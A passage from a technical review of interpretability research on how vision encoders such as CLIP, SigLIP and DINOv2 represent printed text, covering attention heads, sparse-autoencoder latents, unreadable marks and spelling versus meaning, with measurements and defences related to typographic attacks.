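Training a dictionary takes a large set of images and many passes through them. In their July 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues skipped this training and drew directions at random, 16 for each dimension of a head's space. They scored each direction by its attribution to text, using 1,280 images with printed words. The search took 7.5 seconds for ViT-B/16 and less than a minute for the largest model.

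It may seem odd that random directions could reveal anything. The argument rests on the assumption that a network represents concepts as directions. Let **c** be a text direction of length one, and write the vector that a head computes from patch i as

$$\mathbf{v}_i = \alpha_i\,\mathbf{c} + \boldsymbol{\xi}_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of text in the patch and $\boldsymbol{\xi}_i$ is everything else. Projecting this onto a random direction **u** gives

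$$\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{u} = \alpha_i\,(\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{u}) + \boldsymbol{\xi}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}$$

The first term is the signal and the second is interference. The direction **u** is useful if the signal exceeds the interference on the text patches, which requires **u** to point at least roughly towards **c**.

A small space makes this more likely, partly because random directions in it tend to be farther from perpendicular to each other. In a head with 64 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine similarity above 0.3 with any given direction about 0.8% of the time, so about eight of 1,024 random directions would exceed that threshold. In the full space of 768 dimensions, this would practically never happen.

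Second, a head's space leaves out many of the concepts that other heads handle, which reduces the interference. This is the reason that Liu and colleagues emphasise. Let $\|\boldsymbol{\xi}_{\max}\|$ be the length of the largest interference vector among N patches, let $\alpha$ be the strength of text in the weakest text patch, and ignore any extra safety margin. They estimate the chance p that one random direction works as

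$$p \approx \exp\left(-\frac{4\log N\;\|\boldsymbol{\xi}_{\max}\|^2}{2\alpha^2}\right)$$

To have a probability P of finding at least one such direction, a researcher needs K draws, where

$$K \geq \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With 197 tokens and interference as large as the signal ($\|\boldsymbol{\xi}_{\max}\| = \alpha$), a 95% chance of success takes about 116,000 draws. Halving the interference reduces this to 41. The true numbers are several times higher than this approximation gives, but they fall just as steeply as the interference shrinks.

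The derivation shows that finding a text direction this way is possible, but not that it happened. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the interference in real heads. They show directions whose attribution maps concentrate on letters, but a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the text direction also responds to other things.

The selection of heads was stable across four sets of random draws. In ViT-B/16, accuracy after the intervention varied by at most 0.1 percentage points between sets, and for each model the heads' scores stabilized at around eight draws per dimension. This stability is weak evidence for text directions, because a head's score is the average over all its random directions, and an average over a thousand draws is stable whether or not any single direction represents text. The average may mostly measure how much the head attends to text patches and how distinctive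 the vectors it computes from them are.

Random directions seem to be enough for finding heads. The team's two papers test their selections on nearly the same set of 5,000 edited photographs with misleading text. Switching off the heads chosen with random directions raised accuracy by an average of 19.3 percentage points across the five CLIP models, compared with 18.9 points for the heads chosen by attribution with the trained dictionaries. So the dictionaries' main advantage is that they give researchers individual latents to inspect.

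### Describing heads with captions

Researchers can also use captions to name CLIP's components, because its text encoder places captions in the same space as images. To describe an attention head, Gandelsman and colleagues collect its contributions to CLIP's summaries of many images, then search a list of candidate captions for the one whose direction explains the most variation in those contributions. They remove that direction from the contributions and repeat the search to build a short list of captions for the head.

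If $h_n$ is the head's contribution to image n, and t is a caption's direction scaled to length one, a step of this search picks the t with the highest variance of $h_n\cdot t$, and replaces each contribution with

$$h_n - (h_n\cdot t)\,t$$

If a head's contributions vary mostly between photographs of pages and other photographs, a caption like "a page of printed text" would rank highest, and the researcher would have a candidate text head without labelling any images. Liu and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Basile and others that also found late-layer heads that recognize letters.

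The result depends on the candidate captions. If none mentions writing, the method can't describe any head that way. If they include both "a page of printed text" and "a white rectangle", the two may fit a head almost equally well. Captions also describe what writing says more often than the fact that it is present, so the method is better suited to finding a head for letters or words than one for writing of any kind. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so the method doesn't apply to it directly.

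Some indirect evidence suggests that other CLIP dictionaries contain text latents. In 2025, Sonia Joseph and colleagues steered CLIP with latents from sparse autoencoders, and Liu and colleagues report that this protected against typographic attacks about as well as Defense-Prefix, a defence that learns an extra token for the captions. At least some of those latents must therefore affect how CLIP processes text, but this doesn't show whether they respond to the presence of text or to its content.

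### The 32,000 concepts of DINOv2

Fel and colleagues built the most detailed dictionary for DINOv2, the one that contains the "Elsewhere" concepts. They trained it on the Base model with four registers, which represents an image as 261 tokens: 256 patches, four registers and a class token. The dictionary has 32,000 directions, which they call concepts, and describes each token with eight of them. On 1.4 million ImageNet photographs, it explained more than 88% of the variation in the tokens.

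Their paper describes concepts for object parts, outlines, shadows, converging lines, motion blur and black or white shirts, but none for writing. This is only weak evidence that DINOv2 lacks one, because the paper discusses a small fraction of the 32,000 concepts. In a summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Fel and colleagues say they studied the most important concepts in this part of the work. They mostly judged importance by how much a concept contributes to classifying objects, outlining them or estimating depth. A reliable text concept could still contribute little to any of these tasks.

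The high share of explained variation doesn't show that the dictionary has a text concept either. If 2% of patches contain text, and text accounts for 10% of the variation in those patches, then text accounts for about 0.2% of the total variation. A dictionary with no text concept could therefore still explain about 99.8%.

The registers are a natural place to look for a concept that signals whether a photograph contains writing, since this is a property of the whole image. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of concepts that are active only on register tokens, compared with one that is active only on the class token. The register concepts they inspected respond to other properties of the whole image, such as lighting, lens effects and artistic style.

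Fel and colleagues also released DinoVision, a public website that displays all 32,000 concepts as points on a map. Clicking on a point shows the concept's activity across an image's tokens. Browsing the map might turn up a text concept, but it would be faster to run the dictionary on photographs with and without text, compute an AUC for every concept, and test the best ones on new photographs.

The new photographs are essential because there are so many candidate concepts. If 32,000 concepts were independent and had nothing to do with text, the best of them would still reach an AUC of about 0.67 by chance on 100 photographs of each kind. The new set should also include fences and striped shirts, because some of DINOv2's depth concepts respond to abrupt changes in fine detail, and a block of print on a plain wall creates such a change.

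### Do the same latents come back?

Sparse autoencoders are often criticised because training one twice on the same data can give two different dictionaries. If a text latent appears in only one of them, it may reflect the autoencoder's starting weights more than the vision encoder being studied. To address this, Fel and colleagues require every direction in their dictionary to be a weighted average of real token vectors, which they approximate with 128,000 cluster centres. This keeps the directions close to vectors the network actually computes and makes the dictionary more reproducible.

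Liu and colleagues instead retrained their ViT-B/16 dictionaries from two new random starts. The rankings of heads by Clarity Score were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.989, and the selected heads didn't change. This is good evidence that the choice of heads doesn't depend on one training run. But a head's score averages over a thousand latents, so it could stay the same even if every latent changed. A stricter test would match each text latent from one run with its closest counterpart in another and check whether the two in each pair respond to the same words.

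The selection was less stable in InternVL3.5. Two training runs picked the same heads in the earliest layer involved, but in the deepest layer only a quarter of the heads picked by either run were picked by both. Switching off the selected heads had no effect on this model's accuracy, so Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have no localised text circuit.

A second objection is that the labels may be unreliable, because researchers usually name a latent after looking at a handful of images. Liu and colleagues show only four for each. The images that activate a latent most strongly are also the least typical. If a latent is active on 10,000 photographs and only a third of them contain writing, its top four could still all be book covers. Sampling images from the whole range of activity would reveal the photographs without writing. Searching a different collection also helps. A DINOv2 latent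 studied by Stevens and colleagues seemed to represent Brazil until a larger search turned up lamps.

Fel and colleagues question whether concepts in DINOv2 are single directions at all. They propose that each token is a sum of several mixtures, each blending a few typical examples, so that a concept is a region of the space. In a preliminary test, mixtures of about ten examples per image reconstructed the image's tokens as accurately as the sparse autoencoder did. If patches with text form such a region, a dictionary might cover it with a dozen overlapping latents, such as one for headlines and another for handwriting. A search for a single text latent would then fail even though the encoder separates text from everything else.

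## Marks that look like text but cannot be read

A latent active on book covers, gravestones and shop signs might respond to strokes, to letters or to the objects people write on. These usually occur together in ordinary photographs. Unreadable text helps separate them because it has strokes and often appears on signs or pages, but contains no recognizable letters.

### From a word to a blank patch

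Suppose a researcher prints "goose" on a photograph, then replaces it with other marks of the same size in the same place. Each replacement lacks something that the word has. What a text feature does next depends on what drives it:

- **Strokes:** it responds to thin lines of similar width at regular intervals, whether or not they form letters.
- **Letters:** it responds to particular characters that the encoder has learned.
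- **Surroundings:** it responds to signs, pages, labels and other places where writing is common.

The table gives the response that each hypothesis predicts if the marks are on a sign.

| Marks | What they lack | Strokes | Letters | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word ("goose") | Nothing | High | High | High |
| A pseudoword ("griv") | Meaning | High | High | High |
| A real script the encoder hasn't learned | Known letters | High | Low | High |
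| Invented letterforms | Letters that anyone knows | High | Low | High |
| Text too small or blurred to read | Letters and most separate strokes | Falls as strokes merge | Low | High |
| A phase-scrambled patch | Strokes and lines of text | Low | Low | High |
| A word in the background's own colour | Everything visible | None | None | High |

For marks on a bare wall, the surroundings hypothesis predicts a low response in every row, even for a real word. The other two hypotheses predict the same responses on a wall as on a sign.

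Only the unfamiliar script, the invented letterforms and the blurred text show visible writing without legible characters, so the rows at the top and bottom of the table can't separate the effect of strokes from the effect of letters. Whether a script is unfamiliar depends on the viewer. Most people outside southern India can't read Telugu, but an encoder trained on enough Telugu captions might be able to.

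### Scrambled letters in CLIP

The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' experiment, described above, with strips along the edges of images. The researchers ranked each model's attention heads by their attribution to the strip, once with real words and once with scrambled glyphs (a glyph is the drawn shape of a character).

The two rankings were almost the same in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.978) and similar in ViT-H/14 (0.794). Scrambled glyphs also worked slightly better than real words for finding heads that matter for typographic attacks. The correlation with the effect of switching off each head was 0.62 for scrambled glyphs and 0.57 for words in ViT-B/16, and 0.39 and 0.35 in ViT-H/14. Liu and colleagues conclude that their score detects the form of script rather than whether it can be read.

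This favours strokes over letters, but Liu and colleagues' description doesn't make clear whether they scrambled the order of whole letters or broke the letters up. If they only reordered the letters, the results were pseudowords, and the letter hypothesis also predicts a high response to those.

The score also doesn't measure how strong a response is, because it compares attribution on text patches with attribution elsewhere in the same image. If a word gives 10 units per text patch and 1 per other patch, the score is 10/11, or 0.91. If scrambled marks give 1 and 0.1 units, the score is again 0.91, although the response is ten times weaker. A high correlation between rankings therefore doesn't show that the heads respond equally strongly to both kinds of strip.

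Blank borders worked about as well as words in ViT-B/16 but poorly in ViT-H/14. The agreement in ViT-B/16 may therefore have little to do with text, although a strip of texture did worse there, with a correlation of 0.37. The heads in ViT-H/14 seem to respond to something that words and scrambled glyphs have in common and that textures and borders lack.

Liu and colleagues used scrambled glyphs in another test as well. Repeating a few words across many images ruins the Clarity Score, as described earlier, but scrambled glyphs did much less harm:

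| Marks printed on the images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Five words | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 100 words | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Scrambled glyphs | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Overlay without text | 0.61 | 0.25 |

The values are correlations between the Clarity Score's ranking of the heads and the effect of switching each one off. One explanation is that the heads respond to scrambled glyphs, but the glyphs add little to CLIP's final vector that could make two photographs look alike. The scrambled strings may also have been more varied than the words, so few images shared one.

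### Letter detectors can respond to strange letters

Heads may respond to scrambled glyphs because a head's score averages over a thousand or more latents, even though there is evidence that most text latents in CLIP's last layers respond most strongly to particular words. If each latent responds to certain letter shapes, unreadable marks that resemble some of those shapes could weakly activate many latents. The head would then seem to detect script in general even though no individual latent does.

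Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, found a similar effect in a different type of network. They trained a network to recognise 1,000 image categories, then trained copies of it on the same categories plus 1,000 written words. Each copy learned words from one or two languages, and the words varied in font, case, size and position. They then searched a late layer for units that responded more to a script than to other categories such as faces or objects.

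Networks had an average of only 4.2 such units without word training and 40 to 100 with it. Far more units responded to the script a network had learned than to other scripts, which supports the letter hypothesis. But word training also increased the response to scripts the network had never seen. The network trained on English had more units selective for Malayalam than for Chinese, presumably because Malayalam and the Latin alphabet both have rounded characters. It also had ten units selective for an unfamiliar script but not for English.

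So a network that learns letters can also respond to unfamiliar characters, and its response depends on how closely they resemble the letters it learned. This complicates the predictions in the table, because a network that responds moderately to invented letterforms could be detecting either strokes or letters. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could compare invented letters that closely resemble Latin ones with invented letters that don't, keeping stroke width and spacing the same. The responses should differ only if the network is detecting letters.

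### Colour words and hidden letters

In a Stroop test, people see a colour word printed in a different colour, such as "RED" in blue ink, and try to name the ink colour. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave CLIP and SigLIP 2 a version of this test and varied how easy the words were to read. Their images combined ten colour words with ten ink colours. For each image, CLIP chose among ten captions of the form "The word is written in blue color".

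The table covers only the 90 images in which the word and the ink did not match. The published percentages for the font sizes also include the ten images in which they matched, which count as both a word answer and an ink answer.

| Lettering | CLIP names the word | CLIP names the ink |
|---|---|---|
| 48 points | 97% | 3% |
| 72 points | 94% | 6% |
| 90 points, high contrast | 88% | 12% |
| 90 points, medium contrast | 83% | 17% |
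| 90 points, low contrast | 68% | 32% |
| 108 points, running off the image | 74% | 26% |
| Same colour as the background | 0% | 100% |

None of these rows tests unreadable text. Even the smallest lettering was large for an image 256 pixels wide, and CLIP preferred the word most strongly at that size. At 108 points, the longer words probably lost letters at the edges, but CLIP still named the word in about three quarters of cases. The preference may also have dropped because larger letters show more of the ink colour. Teker and colleagues write that CLIP identifies the colour accurately once the word becomes unreadable, and give 108-point text as an example. Their table supports this only for letters in the same colour as the background.

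That last condition hides the letters completely instead of making them unreadable. The image is presumably a plain coloured rectangle, so it isn't surprising that CLIP names its colour. The low-contrast letters were still visible, but CLIP frequently chose the word, so it could often read them.

Pseudowords rarely override ink colour in CLIP's answers. Teker and colleagues replaced the colour words with strings such as "GRIV", and CLIP named the ink colour in 78% of 500 images. In another 10%, the ink happened to match the colour word that the string resembled. CLIP named the colour the string resembled instead of the ink colour in only 6%, for example by answering "green" for "GRIV" in red ink.

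However, the answer list contained only colours. In a separate test, Teker and colleagues printed "zarp" in each of the ten inks and added it to the list, and CLIP chose it every time. This fits Materzyńska and colleagues' finding that CLIP can match nonsense strings to images of them. So CLIP had probably encoded the letters of the other pseudowords too, but no answer on the list matched them. A researcher who looked only at the colour answers could easily conclude that meaningless text has little effect on the encoder.

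The SigLIP 2 results are harder to interpret. Teker and colleagues recorded whether a caption about the word or one about the ink matched each image better. With pseudowords, the ink caption won in 67% of images and the word caption in 28%, and the rest were ties. With letters in the background's colour, the word caption won in 33% of cases and the ink caption in 11%. These letters are invisible, so the word caption can win for reasons unrelated to text. All the percentages in the contrast tests are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that each may rest on very few cases.

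The study is good evidence that CLIP's output depends on letters it can identify, but doesn't show how either encoder responds to visible marks it can't identify.

### Blurring the printed names

Hufe and colleagues blurred text to compare their defence against typographic attacks with simply removing the text. They ran text-detection software on photographs that contained a wrong category name and blurred every box it found. They then measured how often CLIP recognised the object.

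| CLIP model | Ordinary photographs | Wrong name printed | Wrong name blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 74.4% | 46.9% | 68.5% |
| Large | 79.8% | 51.9% | 75.1% |
| Huge | 83.7% | 54.1% | 80.0% |
| Giant | 83.2% | 46.7% | 79.6% |
| bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 80.8% |

Blurring recovered 79% to 90% of the accuracy lost to the printed names. The remaining loss could come from names the software missed, parts of the object the text covered, or CLIP's response to the blur itself.

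These results fit the letter hypothesis but don't rule out the others. A feature that detected writing without identifying the word would not bias CLIP toward a wrong category, so it could stay fully active on the blurred boxes without lowering accuracy.

The same problem affects another result in Hufe and colleagues' tables. On the unblurred images, switching off the text heads raised accuracy by 17 to 22 percentage points. After blurring, it raised accuracy by at most 0.02 points in any model and lowered it by up to 1.1 points. The heads had apparently stopped passing on a misleading word, but they might still have been responding to the smudges.

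The blur was also very strong. It replaced each pixel with a weighted average of a square 51 pixels wide, in which a pixel at horizontal or vertical distance d from the centre has a relative weight of

$$w(d) = e^{-d^2/(2\cdot 25^2)}$$

At the edge of the square, 25 pixels from the centre, this weight is still 61% of the maximum. A single vertical stroke 5 pixels wide would keep only about 12% of its contrast, and the strokes of neighbouring letters would merge. The result would look more like a faint smear than blurred writing, unless the lettering was very large. A low response to it would be hard to interpret, because the blur would remove the strokes as well as the letters.

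A series of milder blurs would be more useful. Hufe and colleagues already have a suitable measurement, which is how strongly the attention head that responds to printed names, and apparently to watermarks, attends to image patches. If this attention fell as soon as the letters became illegible, that would suggest the head responds to letters, whereas a fall only when the strokes merged would suggest it responds to strokes.

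### Latents and neurons for characters

The InternVL3.5 latent mentioned above, which responds to keyboard keys, also responds strongly to typewriter keys, engraved lettering on bottles and stamped metal. Liu and colleagues call it a particularly clean detector of the form of script.

These objects have little in common apart from the characters on them, which counts against the surroundings hypothesis. Most keys carry a single character, so the latent doesn't seem to need words or lines of text. But these objects normally have legible letters or digits, so the pictures fit the letter hypothesis as well as the stroke hypothesis. Because the keys are also evenly spaced, a keyboard with blank keys would help show whether the latent needs characters at all. A keyboard with invented characters would show whether they need to be identifiable.

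A clear response also doesn't mean the model uses it. On InternVL3.5's test images, about 1.8 of the nine selected heads on average gave unusually strong outputs, but switching them off didn't affect accuracy.

For SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, the evidence slightly favours a response to particular letters. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent that responds to the letter "C". Another responds to star shapes and to the word "star", or even some of its letters, on a bottle cap and a sign. These two latents seem to depend on which characters are present. A third latent responds to musical instruments and to music notes, so SigLIP can group marks on a page with the things they relate to instead of with other marks. However, "C" is a simple shape, and the first latent may be responding to that shape, which could be tested with images of horseshoes and broken rings.

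Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, sorted the neurons of an older, convolutional version of CLIP using 495,000 Stroop images. For each neuron, they took the images that activated it most and computed the share of the total activation that came from each colour word:

$$f_c = \frac{\text{activation from images with word } c}{\text{activation from all of the neuron's top images}}$$

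A neuron that responds equally to all eleven colour words has a share of about 0.09 for each, while a neuron for "red" has a share near 1 for that word. Arias and colleagues found both kinds. The neurons that responded to any word were also active on ordinary photographs containing text.

The early layers had many neurons for black, white and grey, which Arias and colleagues link to the basic shapes and fine detail of the lettering. Neurons for particular colour words became more common in deeper layers. Strokes may therefore matter more in early layers and letters more in late ones. But every Stroop image contained a legible word, so even the neurons that respond to any word might need recognisable letters.

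### Encoders trained without captions

No one seems to have published a test of DINOv2 or DINOv3 on invented letters, blurred text or unfamiliar scripts. Gjølbye and colleagues compared legible strings with phase-scrambled patches, but tested none of the unreadable text that falls between the two. The dictionary in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* provides little evidence either, because the latents the paper describes as specific to DINOv2 concern geometry, such as corners, the tops of boxes and the rims of domes.

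The best indirect evidence comes from Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same ImageNet photograph, without using labels or captions. Part of DINOv2's training is broadly similar. The researchers then looked for units in AlexNet that responded more to pictures of words than to pictures of faces, bodies, scenes and other objects.

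The trained network had units that preferred words, and these units kept that preference in a new set of images that differed in colour and content. An untrained network had fewer such units, and their weaker preferences did not carry over to the new images. So a network can learn to respond to writing without being trained on captions.

To find out what the units did, Prince and colleagues set their outputs to zero and measured which of the 1,000 ImageNet categories became harder to recognise. These included book jackets, but also padlocks, wallets and, most notably, insects. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units didn't produce a comparable pattern. Prince and colleagues suggest that thin-lined objects such as insects might provide a basis for learning letters later. They also mention the simpler possibility that ImageNet contains too little writing for text to dominate the results.

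The insects support the stroke hypothesis because they have thin legs and antennae but no letters. A stroke detector would also have passed the original test, which didn't compare words with invented letterforms. Strokes are therefore the best guess for DINOv2, but this is uncertain because DINOv2 has a different architecture and trained on about a hundred times as many images, which may have contained enough text for it to learn common letter shapes.

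Studies of the human brain suggest that the two hypotheses can both be partly right. The visual word form area responds strongly to writing in people who can read. *Reading reshapes stimulus selectivity in the visual word form area* reports that it responds more strongly to words and pseudowords than to invented letterforms, even when people are concentrating on something else. Yet *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), which looks for the pictures that best characterise each visual region, found that many of the pictures for this area showed food. The paper suggests that dense textures and repeated round shapes may resemble strings of letters.

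### An experiment that would decide

The missing experiment would print all seven kinds of marks on the same photographs, half showing a blank sign or page and half a bare wall. The marks would need to match in size, colour, stroke width, spacing and amount of ink, except where a condition deliberately varies one of these. The researcher could make the invented letters by rearranging the strokes of real ones, so that an "A" keeps its three lines but no longer looks like an "A".

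The researcher would first find a candidate text feature by comparing words with phase-scrambled patches, and then measure its response r to the other marks without adjusting it. Training it on invented letters labelled "text" would teach it the answer. Using the responses on a bare wall, the share that depends on the form of the marks is

$$F = \frac{r(\text{invented letters}) - r(\text{scrambled patch})}{r(\text{word}) - r(\text{scrambled patch})}$$

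F is near 1 if strokes are enough and near 0 if the feature needs letters it knows. The contribution of the surroundings is

$$G = \frac{r(\text{blank sign}) - r(\text{blank wall})}{r(\text{word on sign}) - r(\text{blank wall})}$$

which is near 1 if a sign is enough by itself and near 0 if it makes no difference.

Suppose a feature's response on a wall is 2.0 for a word, 1.7 for invented letters and 0.4 for a scrambled patch. Then F is 1.3/1.6, or 0.81. If its response is 0.4 for a blank wall, 0.6 for a blank sign and 2.2 for a word on the sign, G is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. This feature would respond mainly to strokes, slightly to letters and even less to signs. An untrained network might also have a high F, so the researcher should report both ratios for an untrained network as well as the trained encoder. Both ratios are unreliable if the feature barely responds to words.

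A researcher could test whether a feature responds to strokes or to partial resemblance to letters by varying the letterforms gradually. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) does this by replacing a random share of a word's letters with other Unicode characters, and it collects data on how legible the results are. If the feature responds to strokes, its response should stay roughly constant as legibility falls, provided that the replacement characters have similar strokes. The response should fall if the feature depends on resemblance to letters.

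Liu and colleagues had an image generator add text to 5,000 photographs and note that it sometimes got the lettering wrong. Sorting these images by whether people can read the text would show whether CLIP's text heads respond to garbled writing in realistic scenes. Liu and colleagues also list handwriting, extreme warping and very low contrast among the cases their tests don't cover.

For CLIP, the experiment should measure attention heads and individual latents separately, since a head may respond to any script while its latents respond more strongly to particular letters. For DINOv2 and DINOv3, it should include the patch tokens as well as the class token.

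## Content: spelling and word meaning

A probe could detect text in an image just by adding up an encoder's features for particular words, such as "goose" and "piano". To show that the encoder represents the presence of text separately from particular words, a researcher has to find a signal that stays the same when the words change, or that remains after information about the words is removed. Both approaches require knowing what the encoder represents about the words.

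Word triples such as "torch", "touch" and "flashlight" help separate spelling from meaning. "Torch" and "touch" differ by one letter but have unrelated meanings, while "torch" and "flashlight" are synonyms (in British English) with few letters in common. An encoder that represents spelling should give "torch" and "touch" similar vectors, and one that represents meaning should give "torch" and "flashlight" similar vectors.

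### Matching strings that have no meaning

Random strings are a simple way to test spelling without meaning. Materzyńska and colleagues rendered 20,000 of them, each three to eight letters long, as images. For each image, they checked whether CLIP's vector was closer to its text encoder's vector for the same string than to the vectors for all the other strings. They also ran the test in the opposite direction, from text to image, and with 20,000 real English words.

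| Strings | Image matched to text | Text matched to image |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 real words | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| 20,000 random strings | 61.8% | 79.2% |
| All 40,000 together | 60.7% | 76.0% |

Guessing would succeed at most 0.005% of the time. Neither meaning nor pixel similarity can explain the result for random strings, because the strings have no meaning and the text encoder receives characters instead of an image. CLIP's two encoders must therefore share some way of representing letters or short groups of letters. CLIP did better on real words, so familiarity seems to help, though it isn't necessary.

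However, an encoder can do well on this test without recording a string's complete spelling. Each length accounts for about 3,333 of the 20,000 random strings, and the first three letters can form 26³ = 17,576 combinations. An encoder that recorded only a string's length and first three letters would therefore pick the right string about 91% of the time, which is better than CLIP did in either direction. CLIP may be recording some letters of each string and losing others.

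Photographs make the task harder. When Materzyńska and colleagues printed the strings on ImageNet photographs, CLIP matched the picture to the right text for 63% of real words and 49% of random strings. The rest of the photograph evidently causes CLIP to lose some of the spelling, but the final vector still retains much of it.

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* reports a related test of how similar CLIP's vector for an image of a word is to its vector for the same word as text. Similarity was slightly higher for rare words than for common ones, and higher for long words than for short ones. The paper suggests that long words may be more distinctive because of how CLIP's text encoder splits words into pieces. For two-word phrases, similarity fell when the text became extremely long, which may mean that CLIP reads one word at a time.

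### From letters to words, layer by layer

The probes for printed names, described earlier, show at which layers information about a word reaches CLIP's class token. In all five models that Hufe and colleagues tested, accuracy was low in the early layers and rose abruptly in the second half, ending above 99%. Probes for the object in the same photographs improved gradually. One explanation is that many layers contribute to recognising the object, while a few attention heads copy the word to the class token after earlier layers have combined its parts in the patch tokens.

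These probes don't show when the network represents individual letters. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested letters directly in *Reading Between the Layers*. For each letter, they rendered 100 common words that contain it and 100 that don't, and trained a probe at every layer to separate the two sets. Other probes predicted a word's length, its part of speech, its broad category (such as animal or tool) and whether it names something concrete or abstract.

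Guessing is right half of the time in some of these tasks and a tenth of the time in others, so Karki and colleagues rescaled the accuracies:

$$\text{PAG} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{100 - \text{chance}}$$

PAG (percentage accuracy gain) is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect probe. A letter probe with 90% accuracy scores (90 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.8, while a ten-way category probe gets the same score with 82% accuracy.

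In a large CLIP model, information about letters and length appeared early, information about part of speech peaked at intermediate depth, and meaning became easy to decode only about nine tenths of the way through the model. Separate probes trained to recognise a word across different fonts, sizes and backgrounds began to improve about six tenths of the way through. This roughly matches the abrupt rise that Hufe and colleagues found.

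The early letter scores are less certain than the later ones. A longer word is more likely to contain any given letter, so a letter probe can do better than chance by detecting length. Karki and colleagues corrected for this kind of shortcut in the length task by running the probe on blank rectangles as wide as the words and subtracting its score, but they did not correct for it in the letter task. They also report no results for an untrained network, and the previous evidence on random weights suggests that a probe could decode some letter information from one.

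### Shared letters or shared pixels?

Gjølbye and colleagues compared encoders by whether a word's ten nearest neighbours include a partner whose spelling differs by one edit. They used the word directions described earlier, which average the effect of a printed word over 96 photographs. The table adds a second kind of partner, which is either the plural of a noun ("road" and "roads") or the base of a word with a prefix or suffix ("disappear" and "appear").

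| Model | One-edit partner found | Plural or base found |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 35% | 7% |
| DINOv2-L | 44% | 9% |
| DINOv2-G | 37% | 8% |
| DINOv3-B | 65% | 33% |
| DINOv3-L | 82% | 73% |
| DINOv3-H | 61% | 81% |
| DINOv3-7B | 62% | 85% |
| CLIP-B | 85% | 99% |
| SigLIP2-B | 95% | 100% |
| Untrained Base model | 33% | 5% |

The difference between the columns suggests that DINOv2's one-edit score comes mostly from pixel overlap. Replacing one letter leaves most of the ink in place. Adding an "s" to "road" makes the word wider, and because the text is centred, the letters of "road" move left by about half a letter's width. At the middle of the study's three font sizes, this shift is roughly five pixels, which is more than the width of most strokes, so much less of the two words' ink overlaps.

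A network that recognised letters should find plurals at least as easily as one-letter substitutions, and CLIP-B does. All three DINOv2 models find plurals less easily, and their scores are close to the untrained network's in both columns. Even the 44% for DINOv2-L falls just short of the study's threshold for a clear improvement over random weights.

DINOv2 may still encode letters despite this result, because cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest differences between vectors, whereas a trained probe can pick out small ones. Karki and colleagues found strong letter and length information in Web-DINO-1B, which they call DINOv2 but which is a separate model trained by a similar method on other images. In the tests by Gjølbye and colleagues, Web-DINO-1B found 55% of one-edit partners and 29% of plurals and bases, clearly more than DINOv2. The letter result from Karki and colleagues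 may therefore not carry over to Meta's released DINOv2 models.

The one-edit score also doesn't measure spelling alone. DINOv3-H finds fewer one-edit partners than the smaller DINOv3-L, but more plurals and bases. Grouping words by meaning would tend to separate "touch" from "torch", but not "road" from "roads". Text encoders from the Qwen3 family, which receive the words as characters, find only 21% to 26% of one-edit partners, presumably because they also group words by meaning.

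### Signs of word meaning in CLIP

The earliest evidence that CLIP links words to their meanings came from single neurons. In OpenAI's 2021 study of multimodal neurons, one neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

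These neurons show that pictures and writing can activate the same unit, and the dollar signs show that this link can change CLIP's output. Neither result shows how specifically the neurons respond to the writing. Before concluding that the spider neuron represents the meaning of "spider", a researcher would want to see it respond to words such as "tarantula" but not to similar strings such as "spiker".

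Materzyńska and colleagues looked for the same link across whole vocabularies. They rendered class names as images, such as the word "playground" on a white background, and used CLIP's image encoder to match photographs to them. The best match was the correct name for 15.6% of scene photographs from Places365 and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, while guessing would be right less than 0.3% of the time. When the text encoder processed the names instead, as is usual, accuracy was 37.3% and 56.7%, without any tuning of the wording. CLIP's image encoder therefore places a written name near pictures of what it names, but much less accurately than the text encoder does.

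Many words don't refer to anything visible. Vennam, Singh and colleagues (*Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, 2024) rendered sentences from two collections of film reviews as images in twelve fonts. For each font, they trained a linear probe on CLIP's image vectors to tell positive reviews from negative ones, then tested it on all twelve fonts.

Vennam and colleagues score their probes with F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases found. Random answers score about 0.5. For one model and one set of reviews, the probes scored 0.65 to 0.78 on the font they were trained on. A probe trained on Roboto, a plain modern font, scored 0.77 on Times New Roman and 0.75 on a decorative font with gaps in its letters, but only 0.57 on one flowing script. The probes therefore seem to rely on something most of the fonts share.

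The researchers also enciphered the sentences to rule out simple associations with letters, replacing each letter with the one nine places later in the alphabet, so that "film" becomes "oruv". The cipher preserves every pattern of repeated letters and words. If "oruv" occurred mostly in positive reviews, a probe could learn to use it just as it might "film". Scores on enciphered or jumbled text were only 0.53 to 0.63, even when the training and test fonts were the same, and fell to about chance on other fonts.

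The cipher shows that familiar English matters, but this could be because CLIP represents the written form of familiar words better. Materzyńska and colleagues found that CLIP matches random strings less accurately than real words even when they are shown one at a time, and a review contains many words in small print. If CLIP represented "great" and "dull" clearly but their enciphered forms poorly, a probe could learn from its training reviews which words go with praise. CLIP would then only need to identify the words, without representing their sentiment.

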